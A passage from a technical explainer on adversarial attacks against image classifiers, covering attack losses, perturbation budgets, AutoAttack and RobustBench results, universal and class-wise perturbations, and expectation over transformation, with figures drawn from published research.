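The choice of loss also matters, because a higher cross-entropy doesn't always mean a wrong label. Suppose one perturbation gives the true label a probability of 0.35 and two other labels 0.33 and 0.32. The prediction is still correct, with a loss of about 1.05. A second perturbation gives the true label 0.45 and another label 0.55, so the prediction is wrong, but the loss is about 0.80. An attack that perfectly maximised cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation and fail. Maximising the highest logit among the other labels minus the true label's logit avoids this, since the difference is positive exactly when the prediction is wrong.

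### From minimum sizes to robust accuracy

If attacks were perfect, the two problems would contain the same information. Write d(x) for the minimum size of a perturbation that makes the classifier get x wrong, with d(x) = 0 if it is wrong already. Then

robust accuracy at budget ε = share of inputs with d(x) > ε

Take five invented pictures whose minimum ℓ∞ sizes are 0, 2, 5, 9 and 14, in units of 1/255:

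| Budget (× 1/255) | Pictures still classified correctly | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 80% |
| 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 8 | 2 | 40% |
| 9 | 1 | 20% |
| 14 | 0 | 0% |

One minimum-norm run per picture therefore gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Conversely, an attacker can find d(x) by running a fixed-budget attack with different values of ε and taking the smallest one that succeeds. The area under the curve of robust accuracy against budget equals the average minimum size, here 6.

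Real attacks are imperfect, and they fail in different ways. Suppose a minimum-norm attack finds a perturbation of size 10 for the third picture and misses the one of size 5. The measured robust accuracy at a budget of 8 is then 60% instead of 40%, although the mistake makes no difference at budgets of 4 or 12. PGD with a budget of 8 might have found a successful perturbation for that picture, because it can move freely within the budget and doesn't need to keep shrinking δ. But PGD can get stuck where the loss is flat, and a search that follows the border may do better there.

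Fixed-budget attacks can give contradictory results. A perfect attack that succeeds at 4/255 must also succeed at 8/255, because the larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one. But FGSM can succeed at 4/255 and overshoot at 8/255, so a classifier may appear more robust as the budget grows. Neither fixed-budget nor minimum-perturbation attacks can overstate the attacker's power, because every adversarial picture they find does fool the classifier. Evaluators can therefore safely combine attacks and keep the worst result for the classifier on each picture.

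### Where 8/255 and 4/255 come from

An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets each colour value in an 8-bit image change by up to eight steps, or about 3% of the full range. The usual argument for such a limit is that people won't notice changes this small. Yuan and colleagues describe an attack by Sabour and colleagues that makes a network's internal representation of one picture resemble that of another. Sabour and colleagues claimed that a small fixed ℓ∞ limit was good enough for human perception. Their claim supports setting a limit but doesn't determine its exact value.

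The size of the limit is mostly a convention. The usual limit on CIFAR-10, 8 on the 0–255 scale, goes back to *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), which popularized training against PGD. Later papers used the same limit to make their results comparable. By late 2020 the convention was firm enough that an early leaderboard, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, flagged papers that used 0.031, or about 7.9/255, instead of 8/255.

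For ImageNet, the usual budget is 4/255. A lower budget makes some sense for larger pictures, because small changes add up over more values (49 times as many at 224 by 224 pixels as at 32 by 32), but that is no reason to choose 4/255 over 3/255 or 5/255. Cinà and colleagues describe the single budgets used in benchmarks as arbitrary.

The choice of budget can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. If a second classifier has a minimum perturbation size of 7/255 on each of the five pictures above, its accuracy under attack is 100% at a budget of 5/255 and 0% at 8/255. The first classifier's is 40% at both budgets, so it ranks lower at 5/255 and higher at 8/255.

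### AutoAttack and the RobustBench standings

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, tests networks under a fixed perturbation budget but includes a minimum-norm attack. It combines four attacks that researchers don't have to tune. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that sets its own step size. One version uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a ratio of differences between logits, which doesn't change when a network multiplies all its logits by a constant. The ratio helps against very confident networks, where the gradient of cross-entropy almost vanishes. The third attack, FAB, is the minimum-norm attack, and the fourth, Square, makes random changes without using gradients. A picture counts as correctly classified only if the network classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

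A demonstration in the RobustBench software's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *robustbench*, shows how much the attack matters. It tests an adversarially trained network from 2019 on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures, with perturbations limited to 8/255. Under PGD, the network classified 58% of the pictures correctly. Without an attack, it classified 46 pictures correctly. APGD with cross-entropy caused errors on 19 of those, and APGD with the logit loss caused an error on one of the remaining 27. These two attacks, only half of AutoAttack's four parts, reduced robust accuracy to 52%. The sample is tiny, but the network and the pictures were the same throughout, so the six-point difference comes from the attack.

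RobustBench is a public ranking of defended networks based on AutoAttack. According to its description in Ecosyste.ms, it generally admits only defences that have nonzero gradients, use no randomness, and run no optimisation loop when classifying a picture. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. RobustBench also accepts results from attacks tailored to a specific defence and ranks networks by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

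The leading network on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with perturbations limited to 8/255, is a large one from 2024 whose training included 300 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.68% of unaltered pictures correctly and 73.71% under attack. In late 2020, the best accuracy under attack was 65.87%, and four published defences listed on RobustBench scored 1.35% or less. A network without a defence classifies 94.78% of unaltered pictures correctly and 0.00% under attack.

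Second place belongs to MeanSparse, a method that suppresses small variations in the internal signals of a network after training. Its CIFAR-10 entry is the leading network with this step added. AutoAttack alone gives it 75.28%, which looks like a gain of about 1.6 points. A tailored version of APGD, which swaps the added step for a smoother one when computing gradients, lowers that to 73.10%, slightly less than the network had without MeanSparse. The same thing happens on the other rankings:

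| Test | Budget | Leader | MeanSparse, AutoAttack only | MeanSparse, best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 59.68% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

The AutoAttack-only figures come from RobustBench and *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026). *VanillaBench* puts MeanSparse first in all four tests because it ranks by AutoAttack. The other results for ℓ2, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet come from a copy of the project's files that, according to Ecosyste.ms, its maintainers last updated in March 2025. The rankings seem to have changed little since then, and the newest of the 186 networks that Bunzel took from RobustBench dates from 2024.

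Bunzel also measured how much accuracy defended networks lose on unaltered pictures. He compared each one with an undefended network of the same architecture, or a similar one if he had no exact match. On CIFAR-10, the defended networks were on average 7.6 points less accurate in the ℓ∞ test and 3.5 points less accurate in the ℓ2 test. The gap was 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, though the CIFAR-100 figure falls to 14.0 if only exact matches are counted. Bunzel attributes the small loss in the ℓ2 test to its weaker budget, which is well below the ℓ2 size of 1.74 that a perturbation can reach within the ℓ∞ budget.

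### Minimum-norm and fixed-budget attacks compared

Papers on minimum-norm attacks usually report a mean or median perturbation size, and papers on fixed-budget attacks report a success rate, so their results are hard to compare. Cinà and colleagues put both families through the same test. They collected 102 implementations of 20 attacks from six software libraries and the original authors' code. They ran all of them on five CIFAR-10 networks with the full test set, and a selection on four ImageNet networks with 5,000 pictures. Each attack could make at most 2,000 forward and backward passes in total per picture. The benchmark recorded the smallest successful perturbation found, even if the attack would have returned a different one. For fixed-budget attacks, it also searched for the smallest ε at which they succeeded.

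The score compares each attack with an imaginary best attack, which takes the smallest perturbation that any of the tested attacks found for each picture. Let A be the area under an attack's curve of robust accuracy, A* the area for the best attack, ρ the accuracy without an attack, and ε₀ the budget at which the best attack brings accuracy to zero. Then

optimality = (ρ·ε₀ − A) / (ρ·ε₀ − A*)

For the five invented pictures, ρ·ε₀ is 0.8 × 14 = 11.2 and A* is 6. The attack that found 10 instead of 5 for the third picture has an area of 7, so it scores 4.2/5.2, or about 81%. Cinà and colleagues averaged this score over the networks. On CIFAR-10, the best attacks of each family were:

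| Norm | Best minimum-norm attack | Best fixed-budget attack |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | PGD-ℓ0, 66.7% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD-ℓ1, 90.9% |
| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD, 90.8% | targeted APGD, 97.6% |

Minimum-norm attacks score much higher for ℓ0, and fixed-budget attacks score higher for ℓ∞. On ImageNet, the ℓ0 gap is even wider (99.8% against 39.2%), the ℓ∞ gap almost disappears (98.2% against 99.2%), and APGD narrowly beats PDPGD for ℓ1. The score is higher for smaller perturbations at every budget, which is what minimum-norm attacks aim for, so APGD does notably well with an added search. But the search takes time. For ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, APGD took 709 seconds and DDN took 278.

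The older attacks did badly. In the ℓ∞ test on CIFAR-10, the weakest implementations scored 62.9% for FGSM, 62.5% for Carlini–Wagner and 46.8% for DeepFool. DeepFool still changed the label of 98.3% of the pictures when its perturbations could be any size, so it scored low because it failed to find small ones. Carlini–Wagner scored low partly because the test allowed only 2,000 passes, whereas most implementations use 10,000 steps by default and repeat them for several values of c.

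Almost all the top attacks in both families control step length separately from gradient length, and none of the winners uses a fixed step size. These details and the code implementation seem to matter more than the family. For ℓ1 on CIFAR-10, the original APGD scored 90.9%, while one library's version scored about 26% because it restarted from five random points and ran out of passes before it could try smaller budgets. For ℓ∞ on ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues observed that the original used cross-entropy loss and the other version used logit loss.

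## How can one perturbation fool a model on most inputs?

PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack compute a separate perturbation for every picture. A universal perturbation is a single vector that the attacker computes in advance and adds to any picture, with no further optimisation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define such a vector v by two conditions. For a classifier C and pictures x from a distribution μ,

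‖v‖ₚ ≤ ξ

P(C(x + v) ≠ C(x)) ≥ 1 − δ

Here ξ is the budget and δ is a failure rate, not the perturbation. The label may stay the same on at most a fraction δ of the pictures. The probability covers all pictures from μ, including ones the attacker has never seen.

Whether a vector counts as universal depends on both δ and ξ. The perturbation that changed GoogLeNet's label on 78.9% of the validation pictures is universal for δ = 0.25 but not for δ = 0.2. If ξ is large enough, almost any vector qualifies. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise needs an ℓ2 norm of about 20,000 on the 0–255 scale to change the label of most ImageNet pictures, whose average norm is about 50,000. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) therefore prefers a term that names the parameters, "(δ,η)-universal". *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*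 (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) notes that there is no natural success rate at which a perturbation becomes universal.

Some surveys define universal perturbations less precisely. Silva and Najafirad call a perturbation universal if it is effective on all inputs in the training dataset. This is too strict, because even the best perturbations fail on some pictures. It also leaves out the requirement that the perturbation work on new pictures. *The Attack Generator* (2019) is closer to the formal definition, requiring label changes for "a significant part of the true data distribution".

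### The original algorithm

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues build v out of individual perturbations:

1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next picture xᵢ. If adding v already changes its label, skip it.
3. Otherwise, use DeepFool to find the smallest extra step Δv that takes xᵢ + v across a border.
4. Add Δv to v and project the result back into the budget, as PGD does.
5. After each pass through the pictures, stop if v changes the label on more than a share 1 − δ of them. If not, start another pass.

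The projection can leave some inputs unfooled. Suppose the linear classifier with weights (2, −1, 2) gives two inputs scores of 0.09 and 0.15, and the ℓ2 budget is 0.04. The first input needs a step of length 0.03, which lowers every score by 0.09. The second input now has a score of 0.06 and needs a further 0.02 in the same direction. That makes v 0.05 long, so the projection shrinks it to 0.04. The shortened v lowers every score by 0.12, which is enough for the first input but not for the second.

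An input with a score of −0.05 is a worse problem, because v pushes it further from the border. The algorithm would then step in the opposite direction, which would undo its success on the first input. With only two labels and a straight border, a single vector can fool the classifier on inputs with one label or the other, but not both.

Each step of the algorithm uses a minimum-norm attack, but v itself only has to stay within a budget and need not be the smallest universal perturbation. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues get a different v each time they shuffle the pictures. When they compared five of these perturbations for GoogLeNet, the normalised inner product, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, never exceeded 0.1 for any pair.

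### Fooling rates and transfer

For each of six networks, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed v from 10,000 ImageNet training pictures, about ten per category, and tested it on the 50,000 validation pictures. The budgets were 2,000 for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞, both on the 0–255 scale and both about 4% of the average norm of a picture. The last column gives the range of fooling rates when they added the ℓ∞ perturbation to pictures for the other five networks:

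| Network | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ | ℓ∞, other networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% | 39.9–74.0% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% | 42.1–71.8% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% | 55.8–73.1% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% | 53.6–73.5% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% | 39.2–46.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% | 45.5–50.5% |

Fooling rates were at most 2.4 points lower on the validation pictures than on the pictures used to compute v, so v also works on unseen pictures. Even when computed from only 500 pictures, fewer than one per category, v fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set.

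Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call their perturbations "doubly universal" because they also fool other networks. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) says these perturbations have the potential to attack any image and any network, but the table supports a weaker claim. Transfer rates are highest between similar networks, such as VGG-16 and VGG-19, and the perturbation for GoogLeNet fools each of the other networks on fewer than half of the pictures. Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, also object that the test is only "semi white-box", because the attacker had pictures from the other networks' training data.

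Training a network on known universal perturbations gives it little protection against new ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F for five more rounds, adding one of ten precomputed perturbations to about half of the pictures. A newly computed perturbation still had a fooling rate of 76.2%, down from 93.7%. After they repeated the procedure, the rate was 80.0%. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2021) find this unsurprising in *A Survey on Universal Adversarial Attack*, because the network saw only a fixed set of perturbations, whereas ordinary adversarial training keeps computing new ones.

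### How many pictures does the attacker need?

Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: A Survey*, divide the methods into data-driven ones, which use images from the target network's training distribution, and data-independent ones, which don't. The original algorithm is data-driven and needs thousands of images to work well.

Khrulkov and Oseledets (2017), in *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations*, reduced that to a few dozen. They looked for the v that most disturbs one hidden layer, an intermediate stage between the picture and the label. For a small v, the output of layer i changes by roughly Jᵢ(x)v, where the Jacobian Jᵢ(x) is a matrix that lists how each value in the layer responds to each pixel value. Over a small batch of pictures xⱼ, they solve

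maximise Σⱼ ‖Jᵢ(xⱼ)v‖_q^q subject to ‖v‖∞ = ξ

The solution is a generalised singular vector of the stacked Jacobians. An iterative algorithm finds it by starting with some perturbation v and multiplying it by the Jacobians to get its effect on the layer for every picture in the batch. The algorithm gives large effects more weight, carries the result back to the pixels with the transposed matrices, and keeps only the signs. These signs form the new v, and the process repeats. If the batch is a single picture and the loss replaces the layer, the same problem gives the sign pattern of FGSM.

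With 64 pictures, an ℓ∞ budget of 10 and q = 10, the singular-vector method's best layers gave fooling rates of 52% for VGG-16, 60% for VGG-19 and 44% for ResNet50. For VGG-19, 16 pictures were enough for 56%. Khrulkov and Oseledets estimate that computing a perturbation with a fooling rate of about 60% takes roughly a minute with 32 pictures. On the same hardware, the original algorithm took about ten minutes with 128 pictures and reached about 20%. But with more pictures, the singular-vector method levels off at about 63%, while the original algorithm keeps improving and reaches 77.8% on VGG-19 with 10,000.

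#### Methods without training pictures

Mopuri and Garg (2017), in *Fast Feature Fool*, did without pictures in the optimisation altogether. They feed v into the network on its own and try to make every convolutional layer respond as strongly as possible:

minimise −log(l̄₁(v) · … · l̄_K(v)) subject to ‖v‖∞ ≤ 10

Here l̄ᵢ(v) is the average output of layer i. Strong but meaningless responses to v are meant to overwhelm the responses to the picture. Multiplying the layers' outputs worked better than adding them, because a product stays low if any one layer responds weakly. The values of v soon reach the limit of 10, after which further updates have no effect, so Mopuri and Garg rescale v to half the range every 300 steps.

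Fast Feature Fool reached a fooling rate of 80.92% on CaffeNet but only 56.44% on GoogLeNet and 43.62% on VGG-19. The original algorithm does better on all three when it is given ImageNet pictures. It did worse than Fast Feature Fool when Mopuri and Garg gave it pictures from Places-205, a collection of scenes, to attack networks trained on ImageNet. Its fooling rate dropped to 28.17% on GoogLeNet, half that of Fast Feature Fool, and to 73.09% on CaffeNet. The original algorithm evidently depends on something specific to the pictures it is given, and GoogLeNet is more sensitive to this than CaffeNet.

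An attacker can also know something about the data without having any of it. Mopuri and colleagues note that v ranges from −10 to 10, while real pictures range from 0 to 255, so optimising v alone is unrealistic. In a second version of their method, GD-UAP, they add v to random noise with the mean and range of the training pictures, and in a third they add it to real training pictures. Published fooling rates for GD-UAP should therefore specify the version. Chaubey and colleagues give 40.9% for VGG-19 and Zhang and colleagues give 64.67%, probably because the two surveys quote different versions.

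#### Generator networks

Other methods train a second network, a generator, to produce universal perturbations. In Hayes and Danezis's version, as Chaubey and colleagues describe it, the generator turns 100 random numbers into a perturbation, which is scaled to the budget and added to a picture. Training adjusts the generator's weights until the target network misclassifies the picture, while the target's weights stay fixed. The trained generator can then turn new random numbers into new perturbations with very little computation. A generator could satisfy this objective by producing the same perturbation every time, so a later method, NAG, adds a second term to the loss that favors perturbations that have different effects on the target's internal features.

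The images used to train a generator don't have to be real. *Ask, Acquire and Attack*, which Chaubey and colleagues also cover, starts from noise and alters it to raise the target model's logit for one label until the model assigns that label with high confidence. It then trains a generator on the resulting images, called "class impressions".

More recent methods have returned to optimising v directly. DF-UAP and Cos-UAP treat v as if it were a set of network weights and train it on batches of pictures with standard optimisers. According to Zhang and colleagues, this removes the need for a generator and gives better results. They collected these fooling rates for an attacker who knows the network:

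| Method | Pictures used | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original algorithm | ImageNet | 78.9% | 78.3% | 77.8% |
| Singular vectors | ImageNet (64) | – | 52.0% | 60.0% |
| NAG | ImageNet | 90.4% | 77.6% | 83.8% |
| Cos-UAP | ImageNet | 90.5% | 97.4% | 96.4% |
| Fast Feature Fool | None in the optimisation | 56.4% | 47.1% | 43.6% |
| Ask, Acquire and Attack | Class impressions | 75.3% | 71.6% | 72.8% |
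| DF-UAP | COCO photographs | 76.8% | 92.2% | 91.6% |
| Cos-UAP | Artificial jigsaw images | 87.6% | 89.5% | 86.8% |

Training on the right pictures helps, but the method matters at least as much. On both VGG networks, DF-UAP with photographs from another collection beats the original algorithm with ImageNet pictures by about 14 points. The standard test has hardly changed since 2016. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) still uses 10,000 training pictures, or 500 for an attacker with little data, and a perturbation budget of 10/255.

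### "Independently from any input sample"

Machado and colleagues define universal perturbations as "generated independently from any input sample". Read literally, this definition excludes the original algorithm, which goes through 10,000 images and computes a separate step for each one on which v doesn't yet fool the model. It also excludes the singular-vector method and the strongest form of Cos-UAP.

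The wording doesn't even fit all the data-independent methods. Zhang and colleagues list the last four rows of the table as "data-free", although COCO consists of real photographs. These attackers lack the target's own training data. Mopuri and Garg use no pictures to optimise v, but they check it on 1,000 held-out pictures to decide which version to keep. GD-UAP takes its 1,000 pictures from an unrelated collection. Lee, Song and Son (2025), in *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, come closer to the literal meaning of "data-free". They start from random noise and use regions of the developing perturbation in place of pictures. They report that their perturbations transfer to other networks better than data-driven ones.

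Park and colleagues' definition covers all these cases: an attacker can compute a universal perturbation in advance, "independently of the target input". The computation does not use the image under attack, but it may use other images. The target model matters in every case, so *Adversarial Examples: Opportunities and Challenges* (2018) relates the perturbation to the model rather than to the image. Even a method that uses no images depends on them indirectly, through the weights the network learned in training.

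### Shared directions

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute universal perturbations to the geometry of the borders between labels. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation for a picture is perpendicular to the nearest border, so its direction shows how the border is oriented there. If the borders near different pictures had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would need to be about as large as random noise, with a norm of around 20,000 rather than the 2,000 they allowed.

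"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" tested whether the perturbations that fool a model on different pictures share a few directions. It computed the smallest perturbation that fools CaffeNet on each of many validation pictures, scaled each perturbation to length 1, and made them the columns of a matrix. The matrix's singular values show how strongly the columns concentrate along a few directions. They fell quickly, unlike those of a matrix with random columns, so most of the perturbations lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than a picture has values.

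A random vector of norm 2,000 from the subspace spanned by the 100 leading directions changed the label on nearly 38% of a separate set of pictures, compared with 10% for a random vector from the whole space and 85% for the algorithm's v. The subspace clearly matters, but most of the success comes from choosing a good direction within it.

Shared directions also aren't sufficient. In the linear example, all the smallest perturbations lie on one line, yet v still fails on every input that it pushes away from the border. With 1,000 labels, v can avoid this problem by pushing pictures from many categories towards the same few labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues observed this in GoogLeNet. They drew an arrow from each category to the label that most of its altered pictures received, and most of the arrows led to a handful of "dominant" labels. They suggest that these labels occupy large regions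 of the space of images, though they did not measure them.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues later compared two models of the borders between classes, one flat and one curved, in work that Zhang and colleagues summarise. The curved model explained universal perturbations better. A step parallel to a flat border never crosses it, but if the border bends round the picture, steps in many directions will cross it.

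### Universal perturbations as features

Zhang and colleagues describe a second explanation, in which the network recognises v itself. A targeted universal perturbation for the label "sea lion" contains shapes that a person can identify as a sea lion. In a correlation analysis of pictures and perturbations, the universal perturbation dominated the network's prediction, and the picture acted like noise added to it. Individual perturbations did not dominate the prediction.

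This fits the dominant labels, since a pattern that the network treats as strong evidence for one label would push most pictures towards that label. It also fits methods such as Fast Feature Fool, which optimises the network's response to v alone, without a picture. Khrulkov and Oseledets found that their perturbations resemble the images that most strongly activate particular neurons in GoogLeNet, especially in a layer that detects edges. If different networks all learn to detect edges, a perturbation full of false edges should transfer between them. In Khrulkov and Oseledets's tests, the perturbation made for VGG-19 fooled VGG-16 on 60% of pictures, while the one made for VGG-16 itself fooled it on 52%.

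The two explanations are compatible, because a direction that leads to the same label from most pictures is also, for the network, a feature of that label. But the evidence for them is uneven, since the subspace experiment gave a testable prediction and a numerical result, while much of the evidence for features is visual resemblance.

### How universal and individual perturbations differ

Park and colleagues tested the feature explanation more systematically by comparing the two kinds of perturbation directly. They used PGD for both and gave every perturbation a target label, so the only difference was whether v had to work on one picture or on many. Most experiments used a ResNet-18 network and ten broad classes built from ImageNet categories, such as "bird" and "truck", with budgets of 6.0 for ℓ2 and 8/255 for ℓ∞.

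Researchers cut 64 random patches of 80 by 80 pixels from universal perturbations and tested each patch alone. The patches that most often produced the target label also looked most like the target to a person. The researchers found no such recognisable regions in individual perturbations.

Universal perturbations also depend less on position than individual ones do. Park and colleagues shifted both kinds horizontally and vertically before adding them to 256 test images. After a shift of more than eight pixels, individual perturbations produced the target label only 10% of the time, which is chance level for ten classes. Universal perturbations lost some of their effect but stayed above chance.

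One might expect these more recognisable patterns to teach a network more about the classes. To find out, Park and colleagues took training pictures, chose a random target label for each, added a perturbation towards that label, and relabelled the picture accordingly. A picture of a dog with a perturbation towards "bird" thus became a "bird". In the new dataset, only the perturbations had any connection with the labels. They trained fresh networks on it and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures:

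| Perturbations in the training data | Accuracy on ordinary pictures |
|---|---|
| Individual | 74.5% |
| Universal | 23.2% |

Both results are above the 10% expected by chance, so both kinds of perturbation contain patterns that help to classify pictures. But individual perturbations contain far more of these patterns, even though people can't recognise any. This complicates the feature explanation, because even if a universal perturbation is a feature that the network responds to strongly, it captures only a small part of what the network uses to tell the classes apart.

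Universal perturbations also transferred less well than individual ones, both to a second ResNet-18 and to a VGG16 network. This doesn't contradict the transfer rates of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who had no individual perturbations for comparison and counted any change of label as a success. Park and colleagues counted only changes to the target label, and only for pictures where the attack had worked on the first network.

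### The cost of universality

A universal perturbation must be much larger than an individual one. The estimate of 20,000 for random noise comes from √d · ‖r‖₂, where d is the number of values in the picture and r is its smallest individual perturbation. For a 224-by-224 colour picture, √d is about 388, so r has a norm of about 52. The universal perturbation's ℓ2 limit of 2,000 is almost 40 times that.

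At such a budget, an individual attack should succeed on nearly every picture. Park and colleagues confirm this for their ten-class task, where individual perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of up to 6.0 (1,530 on the 0–255 scale) reduced the undefended network's accuracy to below 1%. The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, with a norm of 2,000 on the 0–255 scale, fooled networks on 82.0% to 90.3% of images. If individual attacks would have come close to 100% on the same networks, using a single perturbation for all images lowered the fooling rate by about 10 to 18 points.

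Under the ℓ∞ budget of 10, the same reasoning gives a shortfall of about 6 to 22 points for the original algorithm. For Cos-UAP, which scores between 90.2% and 97.4% on the five networks in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, the shortfall is about 3 to 10 points. Much of the original shortfall therefore came from the algorithm rather than from requiring one vector to work on most pictures. The shortfall is larger for an attacker without suitable pictures. Fast Feature Fool, for example, falls more than 50 points short on VGG-16 and VGG-19.

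These figures apply only to large budgets. At an ℓ2 budget of 100, an individual attack could still change the label of a typical picture, since it needs only about 52. A universal perturbation would be limited to a twentieth of its tested size and would probably change few labels.

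## What lies between one input and all inputs?

An attacker can aim a single perturbation at a set of inputs, such as all pictures of dogs, all snowy roads, or the views of one stop sign from a moving car. Many papers, however, give scope only two values. *CD-UAP* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020), for example, divides attacks into image-dependent and image-agnostic ones, which correspond to individual and universal scope.

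One formula covers all of these cases. Let S be the set of pictures on which the perturbation should work, and t the label the attacker wants:

minimise E_S[J(x + δ, t)] subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

E_S is the average over pictures x drawn from S. An untargeted attack maximises the average loss for the true label instead. Felix Assion and colleagues give a version of this formula in *The Attack Generator*, with the average taken over N sample pictures. Changing the scope then means changing S:

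| Scope | Input set S |
|---|---|
| Individual | One picture |
| Many views | Pictures of one object from different positions and in different light |
| Class-wise | Pictures with the same true label |
| Contextual | Pictures of one kind of situation, such as snowy roads |
| Universal | All pictures |

The sets in these rows are not all nested inside one another. Pictures of snowy roads contain many classes of object, and most pictures of stop signs contain no snow, so neither of those sets includes the other.

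The success rate over S is a better test than the average loss, because a low average loss doesn't guarantee success on most of S. Suppose one perturbation gives t a probability of 0.99 on nine pictures and 0.001 on a tenth. Its average loss is 0.70, and it succeeds on 90% of the pictures. Another gives t a probability of 0.49 on all ten, and some other label 0.51. Its average loss is almost the same, at 0.71, but it never succeeds.

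### Class-wise perturbations

Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations*, define a class-wise perturbation as a single δ within the budget for which C(x + δ) ≠ C(x) on most pictures x whose true label is c. The two-label linear classifier from the previous sections shows why restricting the inputs to one class helps. A long enough step in one direction can fool it on every correctly classified input from one class, but no single vector can fool it on inputs from both.

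In deep networks, a universal perturbation affects the classes unevenly. Benz and colleagues attacked a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 using a universal perturbation with a budget of 8/255. Overall accuracy fell from 94.9% to 20.9%, but accuracy on "bird" did not fall. This would make sense if "bird" is a dominant label, because bird images pushed towards "bird" keep their label. When Benz and colleagues computed a separate perturbation for each class, accuracy fell to around 10% or less in all ten classes.

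To choose the right class-wise perturbation, an attacker must know the picture's true label. Someone who uploads a photograph of their own dog knows it, but someone who adds δ blindly, for instance to a camera feed, does not. Benz and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know the label, so they consider class-wise perturbations useless as attacks and use them for defence instead, by adding them to the training pictures. The resulting ResNet-18 classified 93.0% of pictures correctly under a universal attack, compared with 88.5% after training with a single universal perturbation.

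An attacker may not need any images of a class to compute a perturbation for it. In *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, Gupta, Sinha and colleagues (2019) compute class-specific perturbations directly from a network's weights and report fooling rates of 34% to 51% on ImageNet networks.

A perturbation meant for a few classes usually works on others too. In *CD-UAP*, Zhang, Benz and colleagues targeted five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures like those in CIFAR-10. They first computed δ from pictures of those five classes alone. They then drew half of each batch from the other 95 classes and added a second loss term that penalised errors on them. The network's accuracy was as follows:

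| Perturbation | Five targeted classes | Other 95 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.2% | 70.4% |
| Computed from the targeted classes only | 2.0% | 16.8% |
| Computed with a loss that protects the rest | 16.4% | 53.1% |

A selective attack needs two input sets, one on which the network should fail and one on which it should keep working. Protecting the second set weakens the attack on the first. Zhang, Benz and colleagues still call the perturbation universal because the attacker adds it to every picture, though they concede that it isn't strictly universal.

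### Contextual scope

Assion and colleagues, who had self-driving cars in mind, say a perturbation has contextual scope if it is fixed and changes labels in one or more specific situations. Their example is a perturbation for traffic scenes on snowy or rainy days, which should work from most angles and distances and in most kinds of light.

The difficulty is deciding which pictures belong to S. A dataset normally comes with class labels, so anyone can select the dogs, but selecting the snowy pictures requires a further label and a decision about how much snow counts. Assion and colleagues' sample attacks each start from a single street scene, so they illustrate other parts of the taxonomy but don't test whether a perturbation can work in snow and fail elsewhere.

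### Many views of one object

Turning or rescaling a picture slightly often undoes an individual perturbation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by including such changes in the optimisation. Their method, expectation over transformation, assumes that the attacker controls x' but the classifier receives τ(x'), where τ is a random transformation such as a rotation, a change of brightness or added noise:

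maximise E_τ[log p(t | τ(x')) − λ·d(τ(x'), τ(x))]

The first term is the negative cross-entropy loss for the chosen label, so maximising its average minimises the average loss over all the transformed views. The second term penalises the distance d between the altered and original pictures as the classifier receives them, and λ sets its weight. Athalye and colleagues measured d as an ℓ2 distance in a colour space where distances roughly match perceived differences. At each step, the attacker samples some transformations, averages their gradients and updates x'.

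The same formula works for solid objects. Here x is the object's surface colouring, and τ renders the object in a random pose with random lighting. For a given pose, every pixel in the rendering is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to backpropagate from the rendering to the surface.

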